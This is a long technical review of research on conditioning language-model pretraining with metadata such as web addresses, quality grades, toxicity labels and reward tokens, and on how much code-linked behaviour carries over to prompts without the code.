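A label can also come after the document, where it can't influence the text before it. *Beyond URLs* includes these labels in the loss, so the model has to learn to predict them from the text. In terms of the mixture formula, this trains the code posterior p(c|x) directly. MeCo and CTRL don't do this because they put the code first.

The model trained with two-digit quality scores at the end of each document learned to predict them very accurately, but it averaged only 46.8 on the benchmarks, compared with 47.1 for a model with the three coarse grades at the end and 47.3 for one with fine topic descriptions. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suspect that learning to predict exact scores left the model less able to learn other skills.

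They then used probes to look for traces of the labels inside the models. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. If it succeeds, those numbers contain information about that property. These probes used the model's state at the hundredth token of a document to identify its topic (out of twenty), its quality grade (out of three) or, for a set of newspaper articles, its author (out of thirteen). The probes did worst with the standard model on all three tasks. In the comparison of topic labels, the space for the label was empty, so the information came from the text alone.

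This is probably the best evidence in these studies that training with labels changes how a model processes unlabelled text. A model that represents the topic more clearly has a better basis for inferring the missing code, but it may not use that information when it writes. A clearer representation could just as well make its predictions on unlabelled text more accurate as make them more like one particular source.

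### Recalling facts without their tag

Facts are easier to test than style because one can ask for them directly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens came from "useful" biographies, whose subjects appeared repeatedly. The rest came from "junk" biographies of so many people that hardly any recurred. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk cut how much useful knowledge a model could store per parameter by a factor of 20. When a special token preceded every useful biography, the factor was 2.

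This supports the idea that a model can learn by itself to identify which sources are worth learning from. But it leaves our question open, because the result compares training with and without the token, not recall with and without it. Allen-Zhu and Li add a little evidence when they note in passing that the benefit also appears if the junk carries the token instead. The useful facts are then untagged from the start, so a fact need not carry the token for the model to learn it better.

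An earlier experiment did leave the tag out of the questions. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Separate training texts defined each alias, and every definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers, while those with the second contradicted them.

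In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. All the definitions were correct, but some carried the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. When the researchers then asked about these aliases without a tag, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. So the model could recall facts without their tag, and the tag had influenced how well it learned them.

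The model learned some of the false definitions despite the unreliable tag, even though ignoring them would have helped it with the training questions. This showed in its performance after the first stage, which was slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use labels to keep a model from learning bad text, although the effect was small and the data artificial.

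Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used probes. While the model processed a question about an alias, the probe could not identify which tag had introduced the alias in training, although it could when the alias came before the tag in the definition. So the tag affected the answers, but there was no sign that the model first inferred the missing tag, which the two-step reading of the mixture formula requires. This is weak evidence, since the information could have been present in a form the probe couldn't detect. But it suggests that a code can take effect during training, by changing what the model learns from a text, and then play no part when the model is asked a question.

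### Untagged prompts that resemble a source

Benchmark scores without an address count correct answers, so they don't measure the leakage rate, which is how often the habits of a particular site appear. MeCo's one-point advantage is compatible with a great deal of leakage from any given site or with none.

None of these experiments gave a model an untagged prompt that resembles a harmful source. Gao and colleagues used 4chan's address only as a prefix to quiz questions, and measured toxicity only in text generated from an empty prompt. The two FineWeb-Edu studies used text chosen for its educational value, and the experiments with biographies and aliases had no harmful source. Mukherjee and colleagues have the most complete design, with labels present or absent in both training and testing, but their news articles are not a harmful source.

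*Steerable by Design* (2026) raises the same worry. It uses a simplified version of MeCo with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and writes the untagged prediction as the same mixture over sources. Whoever writes the prompt controls the mixture weights, so a few Reddit-like sentences could put the model into a "Reddit mode". The paper proposes feeding the label in through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Its concern about a "Reddit mode" is an argument about how the model should behave, illustrated by an equation. The argument applies to any language model, with or without codes in its training, because ordinary text already comes from many sources.

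Under the formula, a perfect fit to MeCo's cooldown documents would mean zero leakage, as with random tag dropout, because those documents are a fresh sample from the same corpus. On average, MeCo seems close to that. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of new text, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the reference model.

Averages are a poor guide to small sites, however. The fiftieth most common domain in the corpus accounts for 0.055% of documents, and 4chan is not among the top fifty. With a prior that low, a prompt has to be at least 1,800 times more likely on 4chan than elsewhere before the posterior probability of 4chan reaches one half. Eight tokens that each favour 4chan by a factor of 2.7 would be enough, and rude text needs even less, because many other forums are rude. A model could handle such prompts very differently from its reference model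 without visibly changing its perplexity.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a small experiment that comes closest to a test with prompts resembling the training data. The researchers wrote 50 openings on health and 50 on history, and both kinds of model continued them without a label. GPT-4o then rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for accuracy, coherence and relevance. The health openings resemble the pages of a medical news site in the training data, and the history openings resemble an online encyclopaedia. The experiment therefore has the untagged prompts, the resemblance and the reference model that such a test needs, but the ratings measure quality and don't show whether a text reads like either site.

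On history, the model trained with addresses scored 5.70 and the standard model scored 4.88. But the researchers rated the standard model's unlabelled continuations three times, once for each kind of label they were studying, and the scores were 4.88, 5.19 and 5.52. These should have been the same, because the standard model never gets a label. Compared with the highest of them, the advantage of the model trained with addresses is only 0.18 points. On health, that model scored 8.19, which is within the standard model's range of 7.75 to 8.37.

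## Artificial grammars: how much text replaces a missing code

A web passage about blood pressure may come from a news site, a forum or a textbook, and no one can calculate the exact probability of each source, known as the code posterior. Higuchi and colleagues used artificial grammars, for which this probability can be calculated, so they could vary the length of an untagged prompt and compare the result with the correct answer.

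### A small grammar and its metadata

A grammar here is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only the letters of a sentence remain. Take a tiny language in which every sentence starts as the symbol S and consists of two phrases, P and Q. It has two binary choices:

| | Option 0 | Option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: order of the phrases | S becomes P Q | S becomes Q P |
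| Second choice: spelling of the phrases | P becomes aa or aba, Q becomes bb | P becomes ab or aab, Q becomes ba |

A program makes both choices before it generates a sentence and then keeps to them. The four possible combinations give four grammars, and the two digits that identify a grammar are its metadata. Grammar (0,0) produces aabb and ababb, and grammar (0,1) produces abba and aabba. Grammar (1,0) produces bbaa and bbaba, and grammar (1,1) produces baab and baaab.

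When the digits are hidden, a reader going from left to right has to infer the choices from the letters. If the sentence starts with "a", the first choice was 0, because P always starts with "a" and Q with "b". The second choice stays unknown until the third letter, since "ababb" and "abba" both start with "ab". If all eight sentences are equally common, the posterior probability of grammar (0,0) is 1/4 before any text, 1/2 after "a", still 1/2 after "ab", and 1 after "aba".

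A model must learn to use such clues to predict well if it never sees the digits, but it gains little from learning this if it always sees them.

### Five choices, half of them hidden

The languages in the experiment had five levels with two options each, which makes 32 equally likely grammars. If every symbol expands into two or three others, five rounds of expansion give sentences of 32 to 243 tokens.

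Every sequence began with five metadata slots. Higuchi and colleagues trained models with 0, 1, 3 or 5 of the choices in these slots, starting from the top level, and put a mask token in each unused slot. The model with 0 choices is the reference. For the other models, they masked all five slots in a random half of the training sequences. All the models had 12 layers and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, and their training loss covered only the sentence and its end marker.

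The results below come from tests with all five slots masked. Because the masking was random, the mixture formula should describe a well-fitted model. The codes also contained information that the models could use, since the models' loss was much lower with the metadata than without it.

### The hidden choices after 5, 50 and 100 tokens

The first test used linear probes to predict the five choices from the model's internal state, averaged over five consecutive tokens. A prediction counted as correct only if it got every choice right down to a given level, so guessing would succeed half the time for one level and once in 32 times for all five. Each probe was trained on 7,000 sequences, with 1,500 used for the final evaluation.

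Training with metadata made models worse at recognising the grammar from short texts, although one might expect it to help by teaching them to connect the metadata with the text. On the first five tokens, the probes did about as well as chance on the models that had seen three or five choices, and clearly better on the reference model. Five tokens therefore contained some evidence about the grammar, but only the reference model represented it in a form that the probes could read. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed. The probes gave similar results at four different depths in the network.

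### Finishing a sentence

In the second test, the models received the opening tokens of a sentence and wrote the rest. A parsing algorithm then checked whether the whole sentence obeyed the rules. This gives the grammatical accuracy, the share of valid sentences:

| Choices shown in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
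| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

After five tokens, the reference model completed about 80% of sentences correctly, while the model trained with all five choices completed none correctly. The five-choice model reached 74% after ten tokens and matched the reference model after 25. At 25 tokens, the models trained with one or three choices scored higher than the reference model by about twice the reported spread.

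If we treat valid sentences as the coded behaviour, leakage was strongly negative after a very short prompt and close to zero or slightly positive after a longer one.

### The explanation: easier prediction, weaker inference

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two parts of the mixture formula. Visible metadata makes p(y|x,c), the prediction of the text under a known code, easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to infer the code first. But the model then gets less training on p(c|x), inferring the code from the text, and learns it poorly.

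The model then does poorly on short prompts because they contain few clues to the metadata and it is bad at using them. With a long prompt, the metadata is so easy to infer that even a poorly trained model can do it, and the advantage in p(y|x,c) becomes visible. The paper advises against training with much more metadata than the model could infer from a typical prompt.

In the invented toxicity example, a model that couldn't infer anything from a short prompt resembling the coded text would produce insults about 2.6% of the time instead of 27%. A developer who tested only short prompts might conclude that the model was toxic only when given the code, and then see the toxicity return in longer conversations.

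If the problem is that models are weak at inferring the missing code from text, one remedy is to train that inference explicitly. The model in *Steerable by Design* predicts its own conditioning signal from the text when it generates, so it doesn't have to rely on whatever inference ability it gained from learning to predict words.

### The loss hardly changes

Models trained with and without metadata had almost the same average loss on untagged text. The authors attribute this to the better prediction and the weaker inference cancelling out.

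If the account is right, a model trained with metadata should have a higher loss than the reference model near the start of a sentence and a lower loss later on. But at position 5, the loss was 0.8867 for the reference model and 0.8866 for the model trained with all five choices. At position 10 it was 0.7244 and 0.7248, and at position 25 it was 0.7471 and 0.7476. Across the five positions in the published table, no model's loss differed from the reference model's by more than 0.0005. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy about equally well. Higuchi and colleagues note that the effect of prompt length is absent from the loss, but their explanation doesn't account for this, since improvements and declines in prediction would have to cancel almost exactly at every position.

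The probing result is fairly easy to reconcile with equal loss. In the small grammar, the letters a and b are equally likely after "ab". A model can learn this directly, without separately representing that the grammar is (0,0) or (0,1). So it can predict the next token well even if a linear probe does not detect the code.

The accuracy table is much harder to explain. The reference model, in which codes play no part, scored 0.00 after one token and 0.81 after five. If it drew each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, it would first add four tokens to a one-token prompt. These should look much like an ordinary opening, because the model predicts the start of a sentence well. It would then be in the same position as with a five-token prompt and should succeed about 80% of the time. The model trained with all five choices raises the same problem, scoring 0.00 after five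 tokens and 0.74 after ten.

*PCFG vs LLM*, a set of research notes on grammars and language models, gives a bound that makes the conflict more precise:

probability of a valid sentence ≥ e^(−KL)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which the model's total loss on a sentence exceeds the lowest achievable loss. If a model gives valid sentences a total probability of q, the rest goes to sentences that never occur, which adds at least −ln q to its average loss per sentence. The same reasoning applies to the part of a sentence that follows a prompt.

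If the model trained with all five choices produced valid sentences 1% of the time after a five-token prompt, which is more than it achieved, its total loss on the rest of the sentence would be at least 4.6 above the minimum. Yet a difference of 0.0005 per token adds up to only 0.12 over 243 tokens. If the differences were that small throughout the sentence, the reference model's loss would also have to be about 4.5 above the minimum, even though 81% of its sentences were valid. This is possible in principle, because misjudging how common the various valid sentences are also raises a model's loss, but it would be a strange coincidence if two such different faults raised the loss by the same amount at every position.

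### How the computer chose the tokens

A more likely explanation is that the model didn't draw tokens at random. If it used greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token, the argument above doesn't apply. The paper doesn't specify the decoding method, but there are some indications of what it was.

Allen-Zhu and Li introduced this accuracy measure in earlier work on grammars, where they sampled tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities. Their models wrote valid sentences most of the time even without a prompt, so the reference model's score of zero after one token would be surprising under the same method.

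The score of 0.20 in the table, with its reported spread of 0.40, also suggests greedy decoding. Exactly this average and spread would result if every sentence was valid in one of five batches and none was valid in the other four. Random draws would normally produce a mixture of valid and invalid sentences within each batch. Greedy decoding always gives the same sentence for the same prompt, and very few one-token prompts exist, so a whole batch can easily succeed or fail together.

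Greedy decoding can turn a tiny difference in probability into a large difference in output. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and another model gives them the reverse. Their losses are practically equal, but under greedy decoding they choose different tokens every time. Greedy decoding also tends to produce unusual sentences, because ordinary text doesn't take the most probable option at every step. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that one of their grammars allows more than 2^270 sentences. With so many sentences, a model can fail badly on one without a visible change in its average loss.

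Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make a general version of this argument in *Position*. They prove that two models can be almost equally good on average and still give different top answers to certain prompts. To prove this, they swap the two most probable answers, but only after prompts so rare that the swap barely affects the loss.

They also trained a model on strings with a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, then prompted it with openings that break this pattern, such as "abaa". It still balanced the number of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases. Two further models, trained with helpful or harmful extra data, reached the same loss on normal strings but behaved very differently on the broken ones. These results concern rare or impossible prompts, whereas the first five tokens of an ordinary sentence are common, so any similar effect in the experiment with codes would have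 to start later, once greedy decoding has made the sentence unusual.

Greedy decoding still wouldn't explain why models that saw more choices in training failed more often. At five tokens, scores fell from 0.81 to 0.80, 0.07 and 0.00 as the number of choices rose. So training with metadata probably changed how these models handle sparse evidence, at least on unusual text. But greedy scores, like CTRL's near-greedy samples, don't measure shares of continuations. The equal losses suggest that the share of valid continuations differed much less than the scores in the table did.

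The test sentences are another possible source of the mismatch. The paper defines the test grammar by pooling both options at every level. In the small example, a pooled grammar would allow abbb, which combines P from option 1 with Q from option 0. Half of the pooled grammar's 16 sentences don't belong to any single grammar. If the prompts contained such mixtures, the loss on ordinary sentences would be weak evidence of how the models handle them. But a long prompt has room for more mixtures than a short one, and the models did well on long prompts, so mixtures are unlikely to explain the failures at five tokens.

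Because the parsing algorithm uses the pooled grammar, it would accept a sentence whose second half ignores the grammar of its first half. A score of 0.83 after 25 tokens therefore doesn't prove that the model had worked out the prompt's code. The evidence for that comes from the probes. To separate the possible explanations, one could draw the tokens at random and count how often the continuation follows the prompt's grammar.

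### Prompt length on real text

The web-text experiments show a milder version of the same pattern. In the first study by Fan and colleagues, standard training averaged 46.7 with or without worked examples. The model trained with coarse quality labels averaged 45.8 without examples and 46.6 with five, while the model trained with topic and format labels went from 46.3 to 46.7. All or nearly all of each model's small gap to standard training was gone with the longer prompts.

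These are small differences between single training runs, and performance did not collapse as it did in the grammars. Worked examples reveal a source, but they also show the model how to answer. On CommonsenseQA, where quality labels did the most harm, the deficit was about four points with or without the examples.

In the later study, Fan and colleagues got the opposite result from their probes, with the standard model doing worst. But they mostly probed the hundredth token, and the gap between the models in the grammars had largely closed by that point, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Their probes were also small neural networks, which can detect information that a linear probe misses. A direct comparison would need the same probes on the first few tokens of web pages.

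A fine-tuning experiment suggests that a model can rely heavily on a label and still be able to answer from the content. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of CommonsenseQA questions. When they removed the note, the models still answered most questions correctly. These models were already pretrained and could probably answer many of the questions before fine-tuning, while the grammar models had to learn everything from the labelled data. Codes may therefore do more to prevent a model from learning an inference than to remove one it already makes.

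### From grammars to unwanted behaviour

The prompt lengths in the grammar experiment can't be converted directly into numbers of English words. Each artificial token is one of a handful of symbols, and a single word such as "plaintiff" can reveal more about its source than several of these tokens. Grammar metadata also determines exactly which rules apply, while a web address or quality score is only loosely related to the text. The 32 grammars were equally common, whereas a developer who wants to contain toxic text usually has much less toxic text than harmless text.

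Validity is also an imperfect substitute for an unwanted behaviour. A single wrong token makes a hundred-token sentence fail the grammar test, but one phrase can make a text toxic even if the rest contains many errors. So a model that is bad at inferring its code could score zero on the grammar test and still produce some insults after a short hostile prompt.

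## Toxicity labels tested with and without the label

Prabhumoye and colleagues worked with toxic text instead of artificial grammars. They labelled pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic, then gave the finished models about 100,000 real prompts twice, once with the non-toxic label in front and once with no label. They also gave these prompts to a reference model and to a model trained without the most toxic text. The study dates from 2023 and its models had no instruction training, so it is a poor guide to current chatbots, but it makes the comparison that the web-address experiments left out.

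### Two kinds of label

Prabhumoye and colleagues split a corpus of web pages, books, news and code into samples of 2,000 tokens. They scored each sample with Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion.

One method put a score before the sample, either "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1". These were the only two values, so a sample that scored 0.8 also got the label 0.5. The other method used a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post", or an instruction to the same effect. Both methods left most of the text alone:

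| Perspective score of the sample | Share of the corpus | Labelled by the score method | Labelled by the sentence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 4.14% | 90% | 90% |
| from 0.1 to below 0.5 | 61.27% | none | none |
| below 0.1 | 34.59% | 50% | 90% |

Prabhumoye and colleagues left some toxic samples unlabelled on purpose, to help the model generalise.

They trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on 96 million samples (roughly 190 billion tokens) and on 150 million samples (roughly 300 billion tokens). For the filtered model, they replaced every sample with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more with a less toxic one, so it trained on as much text as the others.

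### The same prompts with and without the label

The prompts and both measures came from Gehman and colleagues' tests of CTRL. Each model generated 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens per prompt. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored 0.5 or more. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.

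If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.36 would mean that about 1.8% of continuations were toxic, not 36%.

Each cell gives toxicity probability first and expected maximum toxicity second:

| Model and prompt | 357M, 96M samples | 357M, 150M samples | 1.3B, 96M samples | 1.3B, 150M samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.37 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
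| Filtered model | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.41 |
| Score method, no label | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.42 |
| Sentence method, no label | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.42 |
| Score method, non-toxic label | 0.18 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.32 |
| Sentence method, non-toxic label | 0.15 / 0.31 | 0.14 / 0.31 | 0.15 / 0.31 | 0.14 / 0.31 |

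The sentence method cut toxicity probability by an average of 61% relative to the reference model with the non-toxic label, and the same models cut it by 8% without the label. The score method cut it by 54% with the label and 11% without. Prabhumoye and colleagues put the gain from using the label at 54 percentage points for sentences and 43 for scores.

So without the label, the sentence method keeps about an eighth of its benefit and the score method about a fifth. The results for expected maximum toxicity are similar. It fell by 29% with the sentence label and 3% without it, and by 26% with the score label and 5% without it.

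Filtering, which replaced the toxic 4% of the text, cut toxicity probability by 17%, more than either labelling method did on untagged prompts. It would therefore have been the better choice for a developer whose users will not type a label. Stricter filters reduced toxicity further. On the smallest set-up, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 increased the reduction from 18.5% to 36.8%.

For both methods, models trained with a toxic label were slightly less toxic than the reference model in all four set-ups when no label was given. Training with the label therefore did not make the models more toxic by default, but it also did little to confine the toxicity to the label.

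### Why the label does more than the filter

Labelling and filtering divided the corpus at different points, so the gap between 61% and 17% doesn't by itself show that labelling works better. The filter removed the most toxic 4% of samples. The non-toxic label marked samples from the cleanest third, so a model given this label should write like that third. A fair comparison would be with a model trained only on very clean text.

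In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on a different web corpus after removing every document that scored above 0.1 for toxicity on Perspective, which left 57% of the documents. If we weight their results by the shares of toxic and non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell by about 48%. The corpora and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but strict filtering seems to achieve much of the label's effect without a label in the prompt.

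The filtered model also gives a rough estimate of how much toxicity should fall on untagged prompts. The unlabelled text contained so few toxic samples that a well-fitted model should have responded to an untagged prompt almost as if it had been trained without them. Even then, toxicity would probably have fallen by about 17%, not by the factor of three in the invented example of selective labelling. Most of the toxic continuations apparently didn't depend on those samples. A 2,000-token sample can contain an insult and still score below 0.5, and neither method labelled anything between 0.1 and 0.5.

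Labelling the clean text may have hurt the models' results on untagged prompts. Under the sentence method, samples from the cleanest group made up only 5% of the unlabelled text, compared with 35% of the whole corpus. Text without a label was therefore less likely to be very clean, as well as less likely to be very toxic.

Runs with fewer labels loosely fit this idea. Prabhumoye and colleagues added the sentence label to 11%, 50% and 90% of the cleanest samples. Averaged over the four set-ups, toxicity probability with the label fell by 44%, 56% and 61%, respectively. Without the label, it fell by 10%, 10% and 8%, so more labelling improved control but, if anything, made the default slightly worse.

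The same runs suggest that it hardly mattered whether the label was a sentence or a score. In the main experiment, the sentence method labelled 90% of the cleanest samples and the score method only 50%. When the score method also labelled 90%, on the smallest set-up, toxicity probability with the label fell by 59.9%, against 59.3% for sentences. It fell by only 7% when scores were given to two decimal places instead of just as 0.1 and 0.5.

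Training with labels may reduce toxicity on unlabelled prompts more in larger models. With the sentence method and 150 million samples, toxicity on these prompts fell by 5.4% at 357 million parameters, 9.2% at 1.3 billion and 13.4% at 8.3 billion. At the largest size, filtering reduced toxicity by 19.6% and prompting with the label reduced it by 69.5%. But with the score method, the reduction on unlabelled prompts was slightly smaller at the larger of the two sizes tested, so I would not extend this trend to much larger models.

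### Toxic prompts

The published figures pool all the prompts, so they don't show how the models continued toxic prompts, which most resemble the text labelled toxic. Toxic prompts make up 22% of the set, and without a label the sentence method lowered the overall toxicity probability by about 2.8 percentage points. If the rate on the other prompts did not rise, the rate on toxic prompts fell by at most about 13 points. For the score method, the same calculation gives a limit of 18 points.

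Ordinary models start from a high rate on these prompts, 88% for GPT-2 in Gehman and colleagues' tests and 87% for Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model. A 13-point drop would leave about 74%, which is the most favourable reading unless results on non-toxic prompts got worse.

The real drop was probably smaller. Welbl and colleagues tested three strengths of filter, and each produced a smaller relative reduction on toxic prompts than on non-toxic ones. The strictest filter, which removed 78% of the documents, lowered the rate from 44% to 17% on non-toxic prompts (a reduction of about 61%) and from 87% to 41% on toxic prompts (about 53%). If the labels worked similarly, the model still produced toxic text at more than 90% of the reference rate when given toxic prompts without a label.

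With the non-toxic label, the overall rate of toxic text was 0.15. Even if all of that text followed toxic prompts, at most two thirds of those prompts could have led to it. So if the models' reference rate on toxic prompts was near 87%, they must have improved on those prompts too when given the label.

Splitting the results by prompt score would still be an imperfect test of resemblance. Gehman and colleagues took equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, so about half of the full sentences were toxic. They used half-sentences as prompts, and only 22% of these scored as toxic, so more than a quarter of the prompts must be harmless-looking openings of toxic sentences. Some of these openings may resemble toxic text in subject or tone without containing anything that Perspective flags.

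### Missing comparisons

Prabhumoye and colleagues never put the toxic label before a prompt. They say, plausibly, that it would produce toxic text, but they give no rate, so we can't tell how far the untagged models were from the behaviour the toxic label would bring out.

They also didn't give the non-toxic label to the reference model. "This is a non-toxic post" is ordinary English, so a model trained without labels could also respond to it. Gao and colleagues found that Wikipedia's address also made their standard model less toxic. A similar effect may explain part of the 61%.

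The continuations were short as well. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge whether a text is toxic, and that cutting a text off mid-word can create what looks like a swear word. Short continuations also can't show whether a model that starts mildly becomes more hostile as its own output becomes further evidence about the source of the text.

### One classifier for labels and grades

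Perspective was used to assign the labels, select the text for the filter and grade the results. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this kind of circular evaluation hides the classifier's mistakes. For example, Perspective gives unduly high toxicity scores to African-American English and to harmless statements about being gay. A model that avoided such text after a non-toxic label would appear less toxic, even though it had only learned the classifier's biases.

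Prabhumoye and colleagues defended their use of Perspective with an earlier finding that its scores correlate closely with human ratings. But Welbl and colleagues found that after they had strongly reduced a model's toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. This disagreement casts more doubt on the size of the improvement with the label than on the small difference between untagged models and the reference model.

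The labels themselves may also have been unreliable. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit the official documentation doesn't mention. A sample of 2,000 tokens has about 10,000 characters. If the limit applied here, each label was based on only about the first twentieth of its sample, and plenty of toxic text could have passed as clean. That would weaken both the filter and what the model could learn from a missing label.

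### Later versions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested both labelling methods again as baselines for a different technique. They used a model of about one billion parameters and tested it only with the non-toxic label, so their results can't be compared with the original study's results without a label. On ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful texts about minority groups, the toxicity score fell from 41.4 for an ordinary model to 22.0 with the score label and 19.0 with the sentence label, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of the original study's prompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with the score label and 30.1 with the sentence label.

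This is at best a partial replication. Li and colleagues trained on at most 26 billion tokens, a small fraction of the original amount. They describe the score label as the actual value from Perspective, a version that had already worked poorly in 2023. They also gave the ordinary model a plain request to be respectful. This lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1 but barely changed the score on the original prompts, so the meaning of a label's words can explain some of its effect on ToxiGen but very little on the original prompts.

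An exact replication will soon be impossible because Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw had already changed the classifier over the years without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the prompt collection with a later version, which roughly halved the number of prompts that counted as toxic. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but those scores can't be used to grade a new model's output.

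Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that a model trained with control codes still learns to produce the unwanted text and only suppresses it later. The untagged figures from 2023 support this. Their alternative keeps toxic passages in the training text but leaves them out of the loss, so the model processes them but isn't trained to produce them. In their tests, this improved the model's ability to recognise toxic comments without making its own text more toxic.

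*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) inserted a warning token at scattered points in unsafe training text and never in safe text. To filter out unsafe text as the model writes, a program checks the probability the model assigns to the warning token coming next and discards the half of the candidate texts where that probability is highest, so nobody has to type the token.

The timing of the tag made a large difference. After further training on harmless maths problems, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against a model that had seen the tag during pretraining, and about 30% of the time against one that had seen it only during instruction training. The first model had also trained on refusals and moral lessons, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. An early experiment by Gehman and colleagues also suggests that timing matters. They added toxicity labels only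 in a short extra phase of training for GPT-2, and even with the non-toxic label in place, toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 88% to 84%.

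## Reward tokens: good and bad labels on each sentence

Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled samples of 2,000 tokens, so each label covered several pages of text. Korbak and colleagues labelled individual sentences instead. Because a new label appears at almost every sentence, their model learns to predict labels and can generate one when it is missing.

### How conditional training works

In conditional training, a model is trained on text labelled by score and then generates text with the label for a high score. The labels here are reward tokens, "good" or "bad", placed before each sentence or line of code, except for a random 1% left untagged. A program scores each piece of text, and the token depends on whether the score passes a threshold.

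Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Training text | What the scoring program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | insults, threats and similar language |
| Personal data | the same number of documents from the Pile | names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and the like |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files | breaches of the official style guide |

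Each model had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Each task also had a standard model as a reference.

The labels were stricter than their names suggest. A single e-mail address made a sentence bad, and a single style error made a line of code bad. For toxicity, the threshold was apparently a probability of 0.00056 from the classifier Detoxify, so a sentence with a 0.1% chance of being toxic would have got the bad token. Many sentences with that token must have been ones nobody would find offensive, which makes it a weaker sign of insults than the toxic code in the invented example.

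The researchers picked this threshold after comparing how several affected toxicity and general ability. They also found that labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which is what earlier work did.

### Toxicity with the good token in place

To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model. Both models started from an empty document, with the good token added for the conditional model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about 13 times lower.

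Prompts also began with the good token in the adversarial and programming tests, and even in the comparison with GPT-3 used to measure general ability. So 0.0011 is the score with the good token, and the paper has no matching score without it.

Theory does give an expected value. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the goal of conditional training as

p(x|good) ∝ p(x) × p(good|x)

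Here p(x) is the probability of a text in ordinary training data, and p(good|x) is the probability that the scorer labels it good. Without the token, the second factor drops out and leaves p(x), which is also what the standard model learns. A perfectly fitted model should therefore score 0.0141 without the token, and leakage would be zero.

The real model was trained on little untagged text. Korbak mentions that Google's PaLM 2 later achieved good toxicity results with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining text, which means training on far more untagged text.

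One of the 2023 runs resembles a very long cooldown, because the model trained with reward tokens for the first half of its data and without them for the second half. Korbak and colleagues plot the model's toxicity over the course of training, but they give no figures and don't say whether the good token preceded the samples they measured. If it didn't, the curve would show the model's toxicity without the token.

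### How a model can label itself

In conditional training, the loss covers the reward tokens as well as the text, so the model learns to predict the next sentence's label at the end of each sentence. Hostile sentences tend to occur together, so after one the model gives the bad token a high probability. Unless that token is blocked, the model may generate it and then continue with another hostile sentence.

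A model that writes its own labels carries out the mixture formula literally. It first draws a code from its posterior, then writes under that code. Over many attempts, this produces the same mixture without the model having to average over the codes internally.

MeCo's loss leaves out the web address, so the model can only infer a missing source implicitly. A model with reward tokens is trained directly to infer the code from earlier text, so it may avoid some of the weakness Higuchi and colleagues found with short prompts.

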